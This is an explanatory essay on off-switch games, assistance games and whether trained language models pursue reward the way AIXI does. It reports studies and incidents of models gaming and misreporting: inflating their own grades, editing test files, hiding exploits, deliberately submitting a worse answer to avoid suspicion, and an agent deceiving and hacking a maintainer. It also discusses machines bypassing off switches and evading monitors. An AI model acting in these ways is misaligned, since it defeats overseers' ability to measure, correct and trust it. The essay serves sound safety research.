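*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person's ability to refuse. In it, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it does not know. The robot can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0.

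Let *π*(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

For example, a gardening robot might be deciding whether to cut down an old tree. Cutting it down is worth 10 if the owner wants the tree gone and −10 if the owner loves it.

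| Robot's confidence that the owner wants the tree gone | Cut it down at once | Ask an owner who never makes mistakes | Ask an owner who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the owner never makes mistakes, asking is always the robot's best choice. A refusal only stops the robot from doing something harmful, so the robot loses nothing by allowing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the robot has, as long as it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

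The robot defers less to an owner who is sometimes wrong. In this example, it asks only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 99% confident that it should cut down the tree, it would do so without consulting an owner who makes mistakes 10% of the time. People sometimes want a machine to defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

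In a more realistic model of human error, people make the most mistakes when little is at stake. Someone who approves an action worth 10 about 90% of the time would approve an action worth 1 only about 55% of the time. That person would be unlikely to approve a disastrous action, provided they could recognise it as disastrous.

The robot also has to treat the person's decision as information. Suppose it is 60% confident about the tree but thinks that its owner presses the switch at random half the time. Waiting is then worth 1, and cutting the tree down at once is worth 2. A random press gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good. AIXI is in a similar position even when people press the switch for excellent reasons, because it may learn those reasons but still counts a press that ends its rewards only as a loss.

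*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty in the standard way, with Nature drawing the person's utilities from a distribution that both players know. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that people and machines are unlikely to share knowledge of this distribution in practice. In its model, the person communicates preferences and the robot estimates utilities from them. When the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about those utilities. A machine that treats its best estimate as certain may therefore disable its switch, even if the estimate is very good.

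### Whether the machine would keep needing people

In the tree example, asking an owner who never makes mistakes gains 4 units when the robot is 60% confident, 1 unit at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. If each question takes up owner's time worth 0.5 units, the robot stops asking once its confidence passes 95%. It then no longer needs the owner but still acts for the owner's benefit. This is a milder form of the replacement problem, and it is serious only if the robot is confident and wrong.

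Assistance games do not prevent this, because *θ* never changes. Once the robot has learned enough about it, people have nothing more to tell the robot about their wishes. The mentor designs have the same feature, since the chance that the agent hands over to a mentor falls towards zero.

The robot would have reason to keep asking if its model allowed people's wants to change. Suppose it is 99% confident today, and the owner's opinion of the tree has a 5% chance of reversing each month. After a month without news, its confidence falls to 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 94%. Asking then gains about 0.6 units, more than the 0.5 it uses up, so the robot asks again. A designer could build in this renewed doubt fairly easily. It would make the robot return to people for guidance, though not for their labour or skill.

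People may also remain useful because they notice things that the machine cannot. If a nurse sees a patient wince and a medical AI sees only the chart, more training on charts will not replace the nurse, though a camera might. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the machine has no useful information that the person lacks, there is a best joint strategy in which the machine always defers, and that if the person has no useful information that the machine lacks, there is one in which it never defers.

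Existing models can make a machine depend on people's knowledge, but they do not guarantee that this dependence will last as the machine learns more and gains better sensors. They also do not make people's work permanently hard to replace. A law or a physical limit might do so, but a sufficiently capable machine could treat either as an obstacle unless its own aims gave it a reason to respect it.

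### When the machine knows more than its partners

Between those extremes, each side knows something that the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The code suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

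| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what the person wants.

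The damage here is small, and the person could fix it by asking the assistant what kind of code it has written. If either side can tell the other everything it knows, the decision can be left entirely to the other. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or adding a limited channel for messages, can make the best assistant defer less often. In a large system, people will rarely be able to absorb everything the machine knows.

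*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person observes, even when the person plays optimally. In a mild case, an assistant might leave a product off a list because it knows the product is faulty. The person then makes a better choice but has less information for judging the assistant.

The requirement that people can judge and refuse is therefore only partly met. The original off-switch game meets it when the person understands the proposal. When the machine has important knowledge that the person lacks, letting people keep the final say can lead to worse results on average, which a designer may have to accept. In the file example, always asking loses 0.75 units per decision.

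### Would interference return?

An assistance game removes the reward signal, but the machine still has to observe people through physical equipment. In their 2022 paper, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that this can bring back the problem of distal and proximal explanations. As Cohen described the argument to Hear This Idea, the machine receives a record of human actions and has to infer their purpose. We want it to infer that people acted to do generally good things for themselves. But their actions also reliably cause human-like actions to appear in the machine's records, and the machine might conclude that this was the purpose. It would then take control of its own inputs to make sure that such actions kept appearing.

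Cohen thinks the machine would have a similar reason to test the two explanations, although the test would look different. He adds that the wrong explanation may start out less plausible than it does for a reward maximiser.

A critic objected in 2026 that this argument ranks the explanations by analogy with AIXI, which does not solve an assistance game because its reward never had to work as a message. The critic also noted that people learn what others want even though they know that everything they see and hear reaches them through their eyes and ears.

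The objection is right about AIXI. Under the wrong explanation, people acted only to put an action into the record, so any action would have done. Suppose a person chooses among four actions, and the right explanation gives the chosen one a probability of 0.9, while the wrong one gives each action 0.25. Each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of the right explanation by 3.6, so ten choices multiply them by about 366,000. By contrast, AIXI's record of good deeds never changed the odds between the box and the camera.

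The wrong explanation could avoid this by specifying that the recorded actions must be typical of people, including their kindness and their taste in trees. It would then make the same predictions as the right explanation, but it would also have to contain most of the right explanation's description of people. This makes it longer, though perhaps not by enough to rule it out if the machine also needs a detailed model of its own records for other purposes.

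Much therefore depends on which values of *θ* the machine considers. In a small game, the designers write the list and can leave out "people want entries in a log". A machine that has to learn the full range of human wishes needs a much longer list, and the objection includes no method for keeping wrong values off it. Assistance games give the machine the right problem, but whether the machine solves it still depends on its prior.

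### Protecting what people want

The machine could also change what people want instead of altering its records. The original assistance game rules this out by assuming that people's wants are fixed. If the model allowed wants to change, the machine would keep asking about them, but it could also influence them.

Suppose a household robot makes perfect tea, worth 1 to someone who wants tea, and poor coffee, worth 0.5 to someone who wants coffee. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants coffee. Asking the owner and then serving the right drink has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the robot can talk any owner into wanting tea, and it scores the result by what the owner wants afterwards, persuading the owner and serving tea has a value of 1.

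*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) identifies a property that would prevent this. If a learning process is "uninfluenceable", the machine cannot manipulate it at all, and learning the reward function works like updating beliefs about a fact. In the example, the fact could be what the owner wanted before the robot said anything. Serving tea after persuasion would then be worth only 0.4, because 60% of owners originally wanted coffee, so the robot asks. The paper also cites an algorithm without this protection. It is supposed to ask a user for a secret password, but it gains indirectly when the user enters the right one, so it has a reason to tell the user the password.

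This is the best formal candidate for protecting what people want, but it needs a fact that the machine cannot affect. Hibbard chose people's opinions at the time the agent was created, but a robot relying on those would keep serving someone coffee for decades, even after they came to prefer tea.

If the machine followed only the changes in people's values that it did not cause, it would follow few of them, because in a symbiotic system it helps to shape people's work, education and conversation. People also want some of this influence. A good teacher changes what a pupil values, and the pupil is often grateful later, but someone manipulated by a machine may be grateful too. Neither assistance games nor uninfluenceable learning specifies which of these changes the machine should respect.

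## How far the argument reaches trained AI systems

Today's AI systems are large neural networks, which do not run AIXI's formula. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another network or a set of automatic tests. Whether AIXI's faults carry over depends on what a network learns from this grading.

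### Why trained systems might come to resemble AIXI

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that started in 2026, expects that reinforcement learners which plan far ahead and learn continually will approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It accepts that this claim still needs a rigorous argument, and is unsure how such agents would approach AIXI or how close they would come. Cole Wyeth, who works at AIXI Labs, provisionally relies on a weaker claim, that AIXI is the simplest model that includes all the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

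The organisation wants to use theory to predict how powerful agents might escape control, and then test the predictions on real models. It also hopes to adapt cautious variants of AIXI, similar to Golden Handcuffs, to agents built from language models. Its staff do not plan to make language models more like AIXI, and one of them thinks language models are already the best approximation of AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues give some support to this comparison, but only for prediction. They describe pretraining as an approximation of universal prediction with limited resources, since a network can predict a huge and varied body of text well only if it finds compact descriptions of its patterns. They leave open how far reinforcement learning teaches a network to plan for reward as AIXI does. A network could therefore learn to predict as AIXI does without sharing its objective.

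Bengio and colleagues argue that AIXI's objective could also carry over to trained systems. On a real computer, each reward is a number stored at a memory location, and the training procedure reads that number before it adjusts the network. Like AIXI, a general-purpose agent that can reach this location would collect the most reward in the long run by taking control of it.

Developers watch models closely during training, so a model may never get the chance to tamper with the location its rewards pass through. But Bengio and colleagues think that a model that understands computers and machine learning well enough could later realise that all its past rewards went through that location. They consider this the correct way to generalise from its training. The model might keep pursuing the rewards it had learned to expect even if they stopped.

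This argument identifies the policy that would collect the most reward. It does not establish that training would produce that policy, or that the resulting model would pursue reward at all.

### Reward can shape a network without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a network during training but does not automatically become its goal. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, shows the difference. After each attempt, it changes the network by

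$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here *θ* is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, *r* is the reward for the attempt, *b* is a running average of recent rewards, and *α* sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make action *a* more likely after history *h*. The update makes an action more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below.

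The reward appears only in this update rule. The network need not predict reward, whereas AIXI compares expected rewards before every action.

Suppose a network would tamper with its reward in one attempt out of a million, and training lasts for 100,000 attempts. It then has about a 90% chance of never tampering during training, and in that case the training rule never directly reinforces tampering. If the network does tamper once and gets an unusually high reward, the rule makes it more likely to tamper again. AIXI, by contrast, can predict that tampering would increase its reward without having tried it.

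Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that fits Turner's view. An agent in a video game received a reward only when it collected a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end, as it had learned to do when that brought reward.

Turner's point does not rule out a network that learns to pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. But they add that working out what the grader rewards is a good strategy on almost any training task, so longer training gives a network more chances to discover that strategy. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a network that aims to satisfy the grader acts the same as one that aims to do what its developers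 intend, so training cannot favour either.

Current training practice limits how much a model can gain from pursuing the reward signal. A critic of AIXI Labs' programme pointed out that developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes are easier to judge, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how a model will generalise. The critic expects developers to give models longer tasks only if the models can still learn what people want from the rewards.

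This is a good reason not to treat current models as small copies of AIXI, but it is less reassuring about later models. BoMAI's safety depended on a sealed room as well as short episodes, whereas many current agents can use the internet. A reward channel that is secure against one model may also fail against a more capable successor.

### Exploiting a task and interfering with its measurement

A model can get an undeserved reward by exploiting a badly specified task, which Bengio and colleagues compare to a company using loopholes to avoid tax. It can also get one by interfering with the measurement of its performance, which they compare to a company influencing the people who write the tax laws.

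*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a clear case of bad specification. A model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the digits 1 2 2 1 1 2 become 12 21 21 12 12 21. The program that grades the answer checks only the last pair, so a model can get the first five pairs wrong and still earn the full reward. The model has not touched the program, which works as written. Checking all six pairs would solve the problem.

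If the model could edit the program, a better checking rule would not help, because the model could replace that rule too. Engineers would have to prevent the model from editing the program.

Developers can also add a monitor that reads the model's work and reduces the reward for anything suspicious. A model may then learn to do whatever the monitor misses, just as AIXI learns what its programmers fail to notice. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) proposes GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update. The aim is to use a weak monitor without teaching the model to exploit it. AIXI has no weights, so the method applies only to trained networks.

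### When a model marks its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. They first proved that if an agent can always give itself the maximum reward at no risk, it does better by manipulating its reward than by working for a smaller one, as in Ring and Orseau's simplest model of the delusion box.

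Africa and Ting then used REINFORCE to train two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds. The models had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise news articles in one sentence. An automatic comparison with a reference text measured the accuracy of the summaries. There were three versions of the training:

| Version | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Average self-grade minus accuracy, on summaries |
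|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score | Does not apply |
| Honest | Yes | An external score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade version, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. The models overrated their summaries even when the grade had no effect on the reward, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 overrating in Selfgrade. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the Selfgrade models overrated themselves by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

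The models interfered with the measurement by giving false grades. But Africa and Ting had put the models in charge of the grades, so the models did not have to discover the reward channel or get past any protection. They may not have had any concept of reward either. REINFORCE makes high grades more common simply because high rewards follow them, as Turner's account also predicts. The study shows that letting a model set its own reward is dangerous, but not that a model would try to gain that power.

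### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, and trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set. In one set, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences.

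The conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences matters because a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style might adopt it, guessing that users would like it too. The documents also never described how a model responded to these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or set either of them against a fictional EU law. This suggests that the model did not shift toward the grader only because later checkpoints absorbed documents better.

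Another experiment set task completion against honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and another set reversed this. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
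|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents. The large difference therefore comes mainly from the copy that became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

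In these experiments, the models pursued their grade without interfering with how it was measured. A model that breaks a promise because it thinks the grader rewards finished tasks is exploiting what it believes is a badly specified task. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a note that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

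A fixed habit can't easily explain these results, because the two copies started with the same habits and differed only in the documents they had seen. The results are good evidence that this training made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed would earn reward. AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on such beliefs. AIXI also makes long plans and accepts small losses for larger later gains, which these experiments did not test.

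The evidence also comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main evaluations. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, we cannot infer from the results how the released version of o3 would behave.

### Models that interfere with their tests

Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that had learned to interfere with how they were measured. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed automatic tests. Both models learned to edit the test files.

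This training also made the models more sensitive to what they believed about their grader. In one comparison of programming styles, the average difference between copies with opposite beliefs rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b in particular seems to have learned a general tendency to satisfy the grader as well as a specific trick. The much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 suggests that similar training does not affect every model equally.

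These models got much closer to wireheading than Africa and Ting's did, because nobody had told them to set their own scores. But they learned to edit the files during training, where doing so earned reward. Bengio and colleagues predict that a capable model would go further and tamper in a new way because it understands where reward comes from. They cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues as evidence that advanced models can already tamper weakly in scenarios researchers set up for the purpose.

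Højmark and colleagues collect further examples from developers and outside evaluators. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. This interfered with the measurement, although the model was trying to read the tests, not change them. Anthropic described a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

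Anthropic also examined Claude Fable 5's internal representations and found that they differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that reward only influences a model from outside, because the model was using information about the grader to earn its reward. It does not show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

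### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* the concern that this kind of training gives models an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

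Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano estimated that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

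One of his examples comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran earlier in the year on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When a maintainer of the software got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, used a second agent to pose as a supportive user, and broke into the maintainer's email.

This is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence that models pursue reward. The person the agent deceived stood in the way of the task but did not grade it, and an agent that cared only about finishing the task might have done the same. By this account, the agent did not exploit a badly specified score or interfere with one. The harm to the maintainer is the same either way, but the distinction affects which fixes might work.

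Christiano's estimates also rest on how quickly AI might improve, how easily others could steal it, and how hard it would be to slow down, so they don't measure how closely current models resemble AIXI. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

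### What would count for and against

Ordinary cheating does not show that stronger training produces AIXI-like pursuit of reward, because a network can learn to cheat as a habit. A better test would be to take a model that had learned to edit test files and move its scores to a database it had never used. If it immediately tried to change the database because it understood that the scores were there, it would be acting on a model of its reward channel, as AIXI does. If it kept editing test files that no longer affected its score, it would be more like the agent that ran past the coin.

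Researchers could also test whether a model weighs rewards as AIXI does. Suppose the model believes that honest work earns a reward of 0.8, successful tampering earns 1, and failed tampering earns 0. AIXI would tamper only if it thought the chance of success was above 80%. Researchers could use false documents to convince one copy of the model that the chance is 70% and another that it is 90%. An AIXI-like model would work honestly in the first case and tamper in the second, while a model with a fixed habit would behave much the same in both.

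A similar experiment could measure the model's horizon. If the model gave up reward in one episode to gain more in later ones, short episodes would offer much less protection than they do now.

The claim would gain support if sensitivity to the grader kept growing with more reinforcement learning in several model families and survived safety training. It would lose support if this sensitivity levelled off or fell as models became more capable. It would also lose support if better graders made stronger models behave well even when tampering was easy, since AIXI tampers even if its grader is perfect.

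Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, because a model that pursues reward has reason to behave well when it thinks someone is checking. Christiano said in his third lecture that models already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. An honest result would therefore count against the claim only if the model believed it could tamper successfully without anyone finding out.

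Grade-seeking is ambiguous too, because a model might want good grades only to protect some other goal, such as by avoiding changes to its weights. Researchers could test for this by trying to convince the model that its grades no longer affect its training or future use. If it wanted grades only as a means, it should then lose interest in them. AIXI would keep pursuing grades as long as it received them as reward.
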